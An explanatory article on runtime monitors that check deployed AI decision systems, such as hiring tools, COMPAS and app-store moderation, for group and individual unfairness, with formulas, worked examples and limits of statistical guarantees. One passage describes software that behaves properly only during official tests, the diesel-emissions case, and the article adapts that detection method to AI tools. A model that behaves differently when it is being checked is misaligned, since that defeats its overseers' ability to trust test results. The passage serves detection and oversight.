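# Runtime fairness monitoring of high-risk AI systems: what monitors can detect and what they miss

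## What a runtime fairness monitor is and what it measures

A runtime fairness monitor is software that tracks an AI system's real decisions about people as they are made and reports whether the system treats groups or individuals unequally. The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a checker reads the record of a single program run as it happens. Older, static methods try to prove something about every possible run. Researchers have built fairness monitors, mostly as prototypes, for lending, hiring, university admissions and the prediction of reoffending. In hiring, for example, a monitor can count the applicants a screening tool shortlists for interview and those it rejects as applications come in one at a time.

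### What goes in and what comes out

The monitor receives a stream of events. Each event records at least a decision, and many also record the applicant's details (the CV, the job applied for) and group, such as women or men. Some facts arrive much later. It may take months to establish whether a shortlisted applicant was qualified, and this may never be known for the people the tool rejected.

Monitoring requires matching late events to early ones. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) does this by grouping all events with the same person's identifier into one trial. The method assumes that trials do not affect one another. This is reasonable for a tool that holds every applicant to a fixed standard, but doubtful for one that fills a fixed number of interview slots, where accepting one applicant means rejecting another. The paper's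 hiring simulation therefore assumes a company that can accept any number of people.

The monitor does not need access to the model's internals. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision-maker as a source of events whose inner workings are unknown, though it assumes that the decision-maker behaves as a Markov chain, a process in which the next event depends only on the present state. Because the monitor works without access to the internals, a trusted third party can run it, which *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) lists among the main advantages of the approach.

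The monitor outputs an estimate, an interval or an alarm, and often all three. Suppose the tool has shortlisted 30% of 600 applicants from one group and 20% of 400 from another. The estimate is a gap of 10 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval of about 4.6 to 15.4 points. The alarm goes off when the estimate passes a preset tolerance.

The gap in the decisions already made can be counted exactly, while the monitor's interval estimates the tendency of the system that produced them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, compare the first to the share of heads in a series of coin tosses and the second to the bias of the coin. They formally define a monitor as a function that takes any finite sequence of outcomes and returns an interval for the fairness value. They also show that if the coin can change in any way, no monitor can give a sound interval for the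 long run, because a coin that has always landed tails might switch to heads tomorrow, and its record so far would look exactly like that of a coin that never switches. Every guarantee a monitor offers about the system therefore depends on some assumption about how the system can change.

The guarantee also comes in two strengths. Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if, at any one moment, its interval contains the true value with a stated probability. The stronger guarantee is uniform soundness, which means that, with the stated probability, the monitor's intervals contain the true value at every moment of the run. An employer who checks the monitor daily and acts on the first alarm needs the uniform guarantee, which requires wider intervals.

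Early on, small numbers make the estimate jump about. If the tool shortlists two of the first five applicants from group A and none of the first five from group B, the raw gap is 40 points and means very little. Baumeister and colleagues damp this by mixing in a prior guess:

estimated rate = (k + γκ) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of applicants from the group so far, k the number shortlisted, γ the guess at the rate and κ the weight of the guess, counted in imaginary applicants. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the two rates become 14/29 and 12/29, and the gap shrinks to 7 points. They used these settings on a simulated company that accepted men at 50% and women at 20%, with an alarm at 10 points. From about the 85th time step the alarm sounded constantly, and on a fair version of the same company it never sounded. A 30-point gap is an easy target, of course.

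The tools are getting easier to use. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a program that lets users set up an alarm with one line, close to the textbook formula, and marks each violation in red on live plots. They tested it on recorded rather than live decisions, using a month of content moderation by the Google Play Store from a public EU database. In December 2025 the store handled over 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically, while the figure for German often fell below 80% and came close to 100% at weekends. The weekend pattern is a decent argument for plotting the numbers over time, since nobody would have known to look for it.

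All of these monitors only warn. Software that goes further and overrides decisions to keep a disparity within limits is an enforcer, or shield.

### How a monitor differs from a test and an audit

A test takes place before release, on data that someone has chosen. An audit periodically examines a batch of past decisions; New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. A monitor runs continuously on real applicants. All three can use the same arithmetic. An auditor who examined the files at the end of the year would find the same 10-point gap as the monitor, but by then the gap would have affected a year of applicants.

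A tester can submit the same CV twice with different names and see whether the system's answer changes. A monitor can't do this, because it records each applicant only once. There are still two reasons to monitor the system at runtime as well.

Large learned systems are hard to verify before deployment. Baumeister and colleagues note that the size of the input space and the complexity of the learned components often make a proof infeasible. Ordinary testing is feasible but can mislead. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied language models used for hiring that showed almost no bias in simple name-swap tests when the prompt warned against it. When they added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed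 by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A clean test result therefore may not hold in a deployment with a different prompt, and reading a model's explanations is no substitute for counting its decisions.

The other reason to measure a system in use is that its underlying model can change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, up to 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. If an employer's supplier replaces one model with another, a gap could disappear or reverse without notice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026)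 describes conflicting results from other name-swap studies. Some find worse advice for names associated with women and minorities, while others find bias against men. Differences in prompts and tasks may explain much of this disagreement, which if anything strengthens the case for measuring a system where it is used.

The people a model assesses can also change while the model stays the same. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, fitted models to 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They then checked the models every quarter for ten years, on nearly 1.6 million operations. Gaps in performance by race and sex shifted over that time. Recalibrating the models to keep them accurate for patients as a whole sometimes closed a gap that had opened and sometimes widened it. Surgical risk prediction is very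 different from recruitment, but in either field a single check before release would miss shifts like these.

### The vocabulary of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that ranks and shortlists candidates falls under a listed use even if recruiters can override it. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It defines the deployer as the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the employer. The main duties for listed uses apply from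 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs once it is in use.

### Four measures of fairness

Let D = 1 mean that the tool shortlists an applicant, let G be the applicant's group, and let ε be the largest difference that whoever sets up the monitor will tolerate.

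Demographic parity holds when the groups receive the favourable decision at nearly the same rate:

|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε

Conditional parity is the same comparison among people who share a legitimate factor L, such as the post they applied for. For each value l of that factor:

|P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) − P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)| ≤ ε

Equalized odds brings in the truth about the applicant. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant is qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists, the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists, and both must nearly match across groups:

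|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)| ≤ ε

|P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)| ≤ ε

Some monitors check only the first of these two lines, a weaker property that goes by the name of equal opportunity.

In the running example 1,000 people apply, and for the sake of the arithmetic somebody knows which of them are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
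| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 | |
| Shortlisted | 180 | 80 | |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 140 | 60 | |
| Shortlisted but not qualified | 40 | 20 | |
| Shortlisting rate | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| True positive rate | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6.7% | 3.3 points |

Whether the tool passes can depend on the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, it fails demographic parity and equalized odds. It fails equalized odds only on the true positive side, because qualified people in group B have a worse chance than qualified people in group A, while unqualified people have about the same chance in both groups. With a tolerance of 10 points, the tool passes on every measure, because the two larger gaps are exactly 10 points.

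The two 10-point gaps measure different things. Demographic parity compares all applicants in each group, while equalized odds compares applicants who are equally qualified, by whatever standard was used to judge that. A perfect tool that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would satisfy equalized odds. But it would shortlist 33% of group A and 25% of group B, which fails demographic parity if the allowed gap is 5 points. If the real tool treated group B exactly as it treats group A, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would shortlist 70 qualified and 30 unqualified people from group B, a rate of 25%. Half of the original gap in shortlisting would remain, because a smaller share of group B is qualified.

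Conditional parity can produce yet another result. Suppose the applications were for two posts. For the first, 300 people from group A and 100 from group B applied, and the tool shortlisted half of each group. For the second, 300 people from each group applied, and it shortlisted a tenth of each. The totals are still 180 and 80, but within each post both groups are shortlisted at the same rate. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The equal rates justify the overall gap only if the post is a legitimate factor, and somebody has to decide that before the monitor starts. If the employer had steered group B towards the post with the lower shortlisting rate, conditional parity would hide the problem.

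Individual fairness, unlike the group measures, requires that similar people receive similar decisions. It needs no group labels, but it does need a way to measure how similar two applicants are. A fairness contract states how to measure the distance between applicants and how far decisions may differ at a given distance. Group measures can miss violations of individual fairness entirely. For example, a tool that shortlisted every fourth applicant in order of arrival, regardless of CV, would score near 25% on every rate in the table for both groups. It would pass demographic parity and equalized odds while rejecting people whose CVs were identical to those of people it shortlisted.

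Some researchers want monitors to track disparities between groups, others want them to compare each decision with those made about similar people, and a third group argues that no monitored number can settle whether a system discriminates. They disagree about how many decisions it takes to detect a disparity, what to do about missing outcomes and systems that change, how the monitor can know who belongs to which group, what should follow an alarm, and what the AI Act requires.

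## The case for tracking disparities between groups

The people with the most reason to check a hiring tool usually can't inspect how it works. Rejected applicants have no access to the model, and an employer who rents the tool from a supplier may have none either. Outsiders can hope to get a record of who applied, which group each applicant belonged to and whom the tool shortlisted. Supporters of group monitoring argue that such a record is enough to expose a biased system while it is still in use, and that the counting requires almost no resources.

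Two research centres have made most of this case. Thomas Henzinger, Konstantin Kueffner, Kaushik Mallik and others at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) built monitors with statistical guarantees. Bernd Finkbeiner, Jan Baumeister and others at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security adapted a language for checking streams of data. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik credit Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky with pioneering the field. In *Fairness-Aware Programming* (2019), Albarghouthi and Vinitsky let programmers write a fairness requirement into a decision-making program as an annotation, which the program then checks as it runs. That approach requires the ability to edit the program's code, whereas the ISTA and CISPA monitors sit outside the program and read only the events it produces.

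### Why watch from outside

A proof about a system is only as reliable as the description it starts from, and Henzinger and colleagues argue that such descriptions are often incomplete or imprecise in real environments. Counting decisions requires no such description, so a developer's wrong guess about who will apply can't distort the count, and a regulator or customer can use it without relying on the supplier's claims. Software that corrects decisions automatically needs more information, such as the probability of each input and output in ISTA's versions.

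Another reason to monitor the individual system in use is that averages across systems can hide bias. Suppose a supplier has two versions of a hiring tool, one favouring men and the other favouring women by the same amount, and gives each customer one at random. The product is balanced on average across customers, but every customer has a biased tool. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever, the expected difference between the frequencies of heads and tails is zero before the pick, but the actual difference will be 0.8 in one direction or the other. They therefore define the fairness value over the run that the monitor observes, since an average over all possible runs would miss the bias.

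### From a stream of events to an alarm

The CISPA monitors use a language called RTLola. The user writes equations that compute new values from incoming data, and defines a trigger, a condition that sets off an alarm. Researchers had already used languages of this kind to monitor unmanned aircraft and computer networks.

After sorting the events by person, the monitor reduces each person's case to a few yes-or-no answers, such as whether the applicant belonged to group A, whether the tool shortlisted them, and whether they proved to be qualified within a year. RTLola handles the one-year limit well because every event carries a time and the language can count the days between two events. The monitor keeps a case open until the answers are in, adds them to the group's totals, and then deletes the case to free memory. It uses the totals to calculate a smoothed rate for each group. It then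 subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, which covers every pair when there are three or more groups, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

The smoothing, which adds κ imaginary applicants to each group, does more than calm the first few readings. If both groups have n applicants so far, a little algebra gives

smoothed gap = raw gap × n / (n + κ)

With a weight of 24 and 24 applicants in each group, the monitor reports half of the observed gap. The simulated hiring company has a true gap of 30 points, so the smoothed gap should on average pass the 10-point threshold once each group has had about 12 applicants. The alarm became constant well after that. Some of the delay may be because acceptances arrive as separate events in the simulation, but chance has a large effect on numbers this small.

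Baumeister and colleagues tested the effect of the weight on a simulated university that allocates seminar places. They generated 2,000 rounds of 100 applicants for each of four allocation rules: first come first served, a lottery, the most qualified first, and a rule that tries to equalise the acceptance rates of men and women in the long run. With a tolerance of 10 points and a weight of 80, the lottery set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising rule. With a weight of 30, it set off only about six times as many.

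The formula above helps explain the contrast. If half of the 100 applicants are women and the weight is 80, the monitor raises an alarm only when the raw gap exceeds 26 points, even at the end of a round. With a weight of 30, this threshold falls to 16 points. An allocation that works to equalise the rates will seldom produce a gap of 26 points, but it may well produce one of 16 occasionally, especially early in a round.

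It is less clear that the monitor should have raised alarms about the lottery. A lottery gives men and women the same chance, so any gap in a round of 100 is luck. The alarms are correct if the monitor is meant to describe the places already given out, but false if it is meant to judge the system that gave them out. In that case, a ratio of 187 shows only that the monitor can tell active balancing from chance. The experiment does not settle which purpose the alarm is meant to serve.

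The smoothing can also create a gap where there is none. Suppose a tool shortlists exactly 10% of each group, and 600 people have applied from group A and 40 from group B. With the settings from the hiring simulation, a guess of 50% and a weight of 24, the smoothed rates are 11.5% and 25%. The guess is far too high, and it raises the small group's rate much more than the large group's. The monitor then reports a gap of 13.5 points and raises an alarm over a tool that treats both groups alike. Baumeister and colleagues' method can avoid this because it allows the guess to change as data come in. At a university that always fills its seminars, for example, the guess can be the number of places divided by the number of applicants. In the hiring example, a guess of 10% removes the false gap.

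They advise choosing the weight and the tolerance by estimating how many applicants to expect, simulating fair and unfair systems with that many applicants, and picking the settings that best separate the two. This is sensible, but whoever sets up the monitor must then decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an alarm, and the method gives no error rate for that alarm.

RTLola can monitor disparities fast enough for practical use. Baumeister and colleagues found that it was faster than both SQLite, a standard database, and RisingWave, a database made for streaming data. They stopped the conditional parity test at 500 applicants because SQLite already needed more than 100 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per applicant. Few employers would mind that delay, but the difference in speed matters for platforms that make millions of decisions a day.

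### The COMPAS run

The best-known real data the CISPA group has tried the method on come from COMPAS, software that US courts use to score defendants' risk of committing another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones.

Baumeister and colleagues sorted ProPublica's data by date and fed them to a monitor as if the events were happening live. They monitored equalized odds with a tolerance of 10 points, a guess of 50% and a weight of 100, and treated scores above 6 as high-risk. COMPAS predicts behaviour over two years, so the monitor keeps each defendant's case open for 730 days. A high-risk label is certain to be a false positive only if the defendant has not reoffended by the end of that period.

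The monitor therefore reported nothing for two years. It raised an alarm less than a month after the first outcomes became final, because the false positive rates of Black and White defendants diverged quickly. The gap stayed far above the tolerance from then on.

This is a good result compared with what actually happened. The first screenings date from January 2013, so a live monitor would have raised the alarm in early 2015, about a year or more before ProPublica's article, and without a team of journalists having to request and match the records. However, the data cover screenings from 2013 and 2014, so every defendant in them had already been scored by the time of the first alarm. Baumeister and colleagues reply that courts use such tools for many years, so two years without a verdict matter comparatively little. That is fair for a tool that stays the same for a decade, but if the supplier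 replaces the model every year or two, the verdict will always be about a model that is no longer in use.

A demographic parity monitor would have produced figures within weeks, because demographic parity can be measured without data on who reoffended. But ProPublica's complaint was about mistakes, and a difference between groups in the share of high scores doesn't show who was wrongly labelled.

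### FairMon and a public stream of decisions

The true positive half of the COMPAS check alone took 30 lines of RTLola. The CISPA group itself says that writing such specifications is error-prone even for experts, which is a problem for a method promoted as usable by outsiders. FairMon, the tool that Baumeister and colleagues presented in September 2026, is largely a response to this difficulty. Its near-textbook notation shortens the 30 lines to 13 and reduces the intermediate values a user must define from seven to three. It also lets the user limit a rate to a recent time window or smooth it with a guess and a weight. The tool checks that every probability lies between 0 and 1, so that a mistake in the specification causes an immediate error instead of silently distorting the results.

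The shorter version updates the true positive rate whenever somebody reoffends, because the outcome is then known immediately. The old version waited until day 730 in every case. False positives still take the full two years to identify.

FairMon's test on the Google Play Store's moderation records is the closest example so far of independent oversight. The records are public because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give reasons for every moderation decision, so the researchers could find that German content stood out without Google's help. They suspect that the store has too few moderators fluent in some languages and relies too heavily on automation for those languages.

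The figures fit that explanation but can't confirm it, and they don't show which users are worse off. German was the language in which humans decided most often, and a German-speaking developer might well prefer that. The monitor measured who gets a human decision, not the quality of the decisions. The platforms also write the entries themselves, so the results depend on their honesty.

In this example, fetching the data took far more of the group's attention than the arithmetic did. Instagram files about 5.5 million statements a day, but one of the checks needed only about 380,000 of them. The group cut the loading time for a day's data from 111 minutes to eight by having the database filter the records before sending them.

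### Estimates with a stated error

The monitors from ISTA report how likely they are to be wrong, which the CISPA alarm does not. Henzinger and colleagues explain theirs with the example of a bank. An applicant from group A or group B arrives, and the bank grants or refuses the loan. If it grants the loan, the applicant repays or defaults. Then the next applicant arrives. Each of these situations is a state of a Markov chain, and each step between states has a fixed probability that the monitor is not given.

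A specification is an arithmetic expression made from these step probabilities. If ρ(Y | A) is the probability that an applicant from group A goes on to the state "loan granted", demographic parity concerns

ρ(Y | A) − ρ(Y | B)

which should be close to zero. Dividing the first term by the second gives the ratio that lawyers and statisticians know as disparate impact, which should be close to 1. A broader version of the language can also express averages, such as the difference between the mean salaries of newly recruited women and men.

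Suppose the hiring tool's first three decisions about group A are yes, no, yes, and its first three about group B are no, no, yes. The monitor records these as 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1. It subtracts the second list from the first, pair by pair, and gets 1, 0, 0. The average, 0.33, is the estimated gap. Because every pair is an independent observation of the same quantity, standard inequalities give an interval around the average.

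Some specifications multiply two probabilities that start from the same state, such as the chance that an applicant from group A gets a permanent post and the chance that such an applicant gets a temporary one. To estimate the product, the monitor takes the first outcome from one applicant and the second from another. A single applicant can't get both posts, so multiplying the two outcomes of one case would always give zero.

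Albarghouthi and Vinitsky calculated a separate interval for each probability and then combined the intervals. This is simpler, but the errors add up. If each of two intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combination may be wrong up to 10% of the time, and its width is the sum of both widths. Estimating the expression as a whole avoids this. Henzinger and colleagues found that their intervals were at least as narrow as the older ones for sums of any length, and much narrower for long sums. Ratios are still a problem, because the monitor has to split them into parts, estimate each one separately and combine the intervals. The older framework also has the advantage that it can combine requirements with "and" and "or" and express conditions on how the program treats individuals.

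When the groups differ in size, the monitor can't pair every decision. With 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, it can form only 400 pairs, and 200 decisions about group A stay unpaired until more decisions about group B arrive. To save memory, the monitor keeps only totals for the unpaired decisions and draws them in random order to form later pairs. This is harmless as long as the probabilities really are fixed, because the order then carries no information.

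### How wide the intervals are

Let t be the number of observations, δ the accepted chance of error (0.05 for 95% confidence), and σ the distance between the smallest and the largest value the expression can take. For a single rate σ is 1, and for a gap between two rates it is 2. The pointwise interval, which is valid at any one moment chosen in advance, extends on either side of the estimate by

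ε = √( σ² ln(2/δ) / 2t )

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent, bounded observations strays from its expected value.

The uniform interval has to be right at every moment of the run at once. For σ²t above 1 it extends by

ε = (1/t) √( 1.064 σ²t [ 2 ln( π ln(σ²t) / √6 ) + ln(2/δ) ] )

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky had reached uniform guarantees more directly, by giving each moment its own share of the 5% error and shrinking the shares fast enough that they add up to no more than 5%. Henzinger and colleagues need far fewer shares because they use a result by the statistician Steven Howard and colleagues that divides the run into stretches of growing length and gives each stretch a share. They call the improvement exponential, which is true of the way the extra width grows over time, but the gain is small at the sizes an employer would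 see. The table gives the half-widths for a single rate at 95% confidence, and its last column shows the older method with shares that shrink in proportion to 1/t².

| Cases | Pointwise | Uniform | Uniform, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.278 | ±0.259 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.093 | ±0.095 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.030 | ±0.034 |

The newer bound becomes tighter than the older one only after about 500 cases. The older bound could also use shares that halve at every step, but it would then give ±0.59 after 1,000 cases, which is much wider than the newer bound. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky did not state which shares they intended.

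The larger difference is between the first two columns, because a uniform guarantee roughly doubles the width of the interval. In the running example, the pointwise intervals for the shortlisting rate are 30% ± 5.5 points for group A and 20% ± 6.8 points for group B. The uniform intervals are ± 11.8 and ± 14.4 points. Each interval covers only one group's rate, and establishing a gap between the two rates takes even more data.

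The narrower, pointwise interval is unreliable when a monitor reports repeatedly. Henzinger and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a monitor that outputs the pointwise interval after every toss. At any one toss, the interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability, but if the tossing never stops, the probability that all the intervals contain it is zero. A pointwise interval is therefore better suited to something like an annual report whose date is fixed beforehand.

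These guarantees require that the monitor observes every state of the chain and that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. The chain must also be able to get from any state to any other and return to each within a finite average time. Hiring easily meets this last condition, because the process starts again with the next applicant after each decision. Fixed probabilities are a stronger requirement, and a supplier who retrains the model violates it. ISTA has separate monitors for some kinds of change.

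Henzinger and colleagues tested the fully observed version on two simulated systems, a bank and a college that admits students by examination. On a 2017 laptop, the monitor needed an average of 13 microseconds per event to update its estimate of demographic parity for the bank, and 22 for equal opportunity. The most complicated specification took 54 microseconds and estimated the social burden of the college's entry requirements, which is how much qualified students spend on average to reach the required grade. Even at that speed, a laptop could handle about 18,000 events a second, far more than Instagram's moderation produces. The monitor stored no more than 46 numbers at a time. Its intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values.

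The researchers knew the true values because they had built the bank and the college themselves, as Markov chains with fixed probabilities. The experiments show that the software meets the theorems' guarantees when the assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about how often the assumptions hold for a real lender or employer.

### When the monitor sees only part of the system

Henzinger and colleagues note that in practice the monitor will often belong to a third party with only a partial view. That party may learn that a bank denied a loan to an applicant from group A, but not the credit score on which the bank based its decision. Even if the full sequence of states forms a Markov chain, the visible part may not, because what comes next can depend on hidden facts as well as on the last visible event. The observations are then no longer independent.

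To get guarantees in this setting, they add three assumptions. The chain starts in its stationary distribution, which means that the long-run share of time spent in each state already holds at the outset. This is plausible for a system that has been running for a long time. The chain is aperiodic, so it doesn't return to a state only at fixed intervals. And the monitor knows an upper limit on the mixing time τ, the number of steps the chain needs to more or less forget where it started. For a pattern of n consecutive events whose value lies between a and b, the pointwise interval then extends by

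ε = √( ln(2/δ) · 9τ · n² (b − a)² t / (2(t − n + 1)²) )

To reach the same precision, the monitor needs about 9τ times as many observations as it would if they were independent, and more for patterns longer than one event.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a fairness monitor on a simulated bank with 171 hidden states, using a mixing-time limit of about 170,590 steps. After some 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval around it still ran from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values. They calculated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for a simple version of the property, the difference between how often "group A, loan granted" and "group B, loan granted" occur in the whole stream. Demographic parity itself, which involves division, would take about a trillion. An employer with a million applications a year, each producing two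 or three events, would need well over a thousand years to collect 4 billion observations. Updates were quick on average, at 18 and 47 microseconds, but individual updates took up to 3.2 seconds.

The main difficulty is the limit on the mixing time. In a second test, a random walk between the corners of a cube, Henzinger and colleagues compared a cautious limit of 205 steps with a sharp one of 7.5. By the formula, the sharp limit makes the interval about five times narrower, or cuts the observations needed for the same width by a factor of 27. But they could calculate both limits because they knew the system, whereas someone who has never seen inside a bank's software has no obvious way to find out how fast it mixes. The argument for monitoring started from the claim that no such knowledge is necessary, which does not hold in this setting.

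If applicants arrive independently and the tool judges each by the same standard regardless of who came before, as in many ordinary cases, the shortlisting rate of group A is a plain proportion, whatever hidden details the CVs contain. The intervals for fully observed systems then apply to it. A monitor needs the billions of observations when it must allow for something hidden that carries over from one applicant to the next, such as a standard that rises as the interview slots fill up. An outsider who sees only groups and decisions may have trouble telling which situation the employer is in.

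## The case for checking each decision against similar people

A recruiter cannot tell from an alarm about a gap between groups whether the tool scored a particular application fairly. The monitors that Baumeister and colleagues built output only rates and differences between rates, sometimes years late, as in the COMPAS run. Even after a prompt alarm, the recruiter would have hundreds of rejections and would not know which to reopen. Supporters of individual checks want a monitor to compare each decision, as soon as the system makes it, with the system's decisions about similar people.

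Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, make the fullest case for checking each decision against similar people, drawing on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They start from the human overseer, who is assigned to watch a high-risk system and can override it. Without tools, she has to search every file by hand for signs of unfairness, which largely defeats the purpose of automating the scoring of applicants. If she just signs off on the scores, it is hard to hold her responsible for the results, because moral responsibility requires knowing enough about what one's decision will bring about. A warning about the individual case, with an example of a similar applicant whom the system treats differently, would give her something to act on before the decision takes effect. Overseers may not use such warnings well, but Biewer and colleagues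 argue that the law obliges organisations to use such tools if nothing else makes oversight effective.

The method grew out of work on diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only during the official emissions test. One way to catch such a car is to drive it almost, but not exactly, as in the test and check whether the emissions stay close to the test values. We can use much the same mathematics to check whether a hiring tool gives similar people similar scores, with the applicant replacing the driving profile and the score replacing the emissions.

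### From similar people to a fairness contract

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a formula in 2012. For any two applicants i₁ and i₂, it requires

d_out(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L · d_in(i₁, i₂)

where P(i) is the tool's score for applicant i, d_in measures how far apart two applicants are, d_out measures how far apart their scores are, and L is a fixed number. If L is 3, two applicants who are 2 units apart may receive scores at most 6 points apart. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

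Biewer and colleagues find it unsuitable for monitoring for three reasons. One is that the permitted difference in scores must grow in proportion to the distance between applicants. Their example is a toy hiring tool that combines five marks, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and special skills, into a score between 0 and 1. Because the job requires a minimum of skills, the score has a small step. One applicant, John, has a skill mark of 0.20 and scores 0.53, while an otherwise identical applicant with a mark of 0.19 scores 0.50. Biewer and colleagues regard this as normal, but the distance between the two is only 0.0045, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow it. A second version of the tool gives John 0.67 and an applicant with a skill mark of 0.13 only 0.49. They regard this gap of 0.18 as unfair, but the distance is now 0.031, so with L = 6.7 the condition permits a gap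 of up to 0.21.

The condition also covers every pair of possible inputs, including combinations of data that describe no real person. Unfairness towards someone who never applies is at most a potential harm, and an overseer cares about the people who did apply. Finally, a monitor would have to compare each applicant with every other possible input, and there may be far too many to try.

Their replacement is the fairness contract, which consists of the two distance measures and a function f that gives the largest permitted difference in outputs for each distance between inputs. A tool keeps the contract for a set of actual applicants if, for every actual applicant iₐ and every possible input iₛ,

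d_out(P(iₐ), P(iₛ)) ≤ f(d_in(iₐ, iₛ))

Dwork's condition is the special case in which f(d) = L · d and the set contains every possible input. In the toy example, Biewer and colleagues choose a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens: 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01, 0.001 + 4d up to 0.1, and 0.001 + 2d beyond that. The difference of 0.03 for the small step is then within its limit of 0.037, but the difference of 0.18 for the large gap is above its limit of 0.126.

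The example makes the contract look slightly better than it is. Dwork's condition applies to all pairs, so if the second tool's score jumps abruptly, two applicants just on either side of the jump would violate it even with L = 6.7. The example still shows that checking John's own case under the straight-line rule would find nothing wrong.

### Searching for a counterexample

The contract still refers to every possible comparison, so the monitor has to search for the most damaging one it can find. Most fairness monitors only record decisions, but this one also tests the tool on each live case by sending it synthetic applicants while the real application is waiting.

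It rates each comparison by the permitted difference minus the actual difference:

F(iₐ, iₛ) = f(d_in(iₐ, iₛ)) − d_out(P(iₐ), P(iₛ))

Suppose a tool scores applicants from 0 to 100. A real applicant gets 55 and a synthetic applicant gets 75, but the two are so similar that the contract allows a difference of only 5 points. Then F = 5 − 20 = −15. To make cases comparable, the monitor divides F by the limit, which gives −15/5 = −3. A normalised score of −n means the difference is n + 1 times the limit, in this case four times. Comparisons that respect the contract score between 0, when the difference equals the limit, and 1, when the outputs are the same.

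The search starts with a copy of the real applicant. At each step, the program generates a new synthetic applicant from the current one, for example by changing a grade, sends it to the tool and calculates F. It keeps a record of the lowest F so far and the applicant who produced it. If the new F is no higher than the current one, the search continues from the new applicant. If F has risen, the step led away from a violation, but the search still accepts it with probability

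exp(−β(F_new − F_current))

where β is a setting. With β = 0.1, a step that raises F by 10 points has a 37% chance of acceptance. Without such steps, the search could get stuck at an applicant whose immediate neighbours all look harmless while a serious violation lies a little further away. The search runs until a time limit, even after it has found a violation, because its aim is the lowest score it can reach. The overseer then receives the tool's output for the real applicant, the normalised score, and the synthetic applicant with the output it got.

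A negative score proves that the tool violates the contract, because it comes with two inputs whose outputs differ by more than the contract allows. Anyone with access to the tool can repeat the two queries. A positive score means only that the search found no violation among the comparisons it tried, and a longer or luckier search might have found one. Biewer and colleagues warn that overseers could mistake a clean result for proof of fairness.

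The proof also assumes that the tool is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. If the tool gives the same person 55 points today and 75 tomorrow, a 20-point difference between two applicants may be noise. A violation of the contract isn't necessarily discrimination, since there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently. Biewer and colleagues leave that judgement to the overseer.

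A smaller problem can arise because the search looks for the lowest F and normalises it only at the end. Suppose one synthetic applicant differs from the real one by 8 points where the contract allows 2, and another by 30 points where it allows 20. Their F values are −6 and −10, so the monitor reports the second comparison, with a normalised score of −0.5. The overseer never sees the first, which would have scored −3.

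### Three flagged applicants out of 4,096

Biewer and colleagues show how an overseer might use the results at an imaginary university. A tool scores applicants to its computer science PhD programme using the rank of their last university, their grade average and their standardised test result. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. The monitor gives three of the 4,096 applicants a negative score.

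Alexa has a low score and would be rejected. Her synthetic counterpart scores far above the threshold, although the only difference between them is that his university ranks one place below hers. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which isn't true of the other. She has found an unfair score and possibly a case of racial discrimination.

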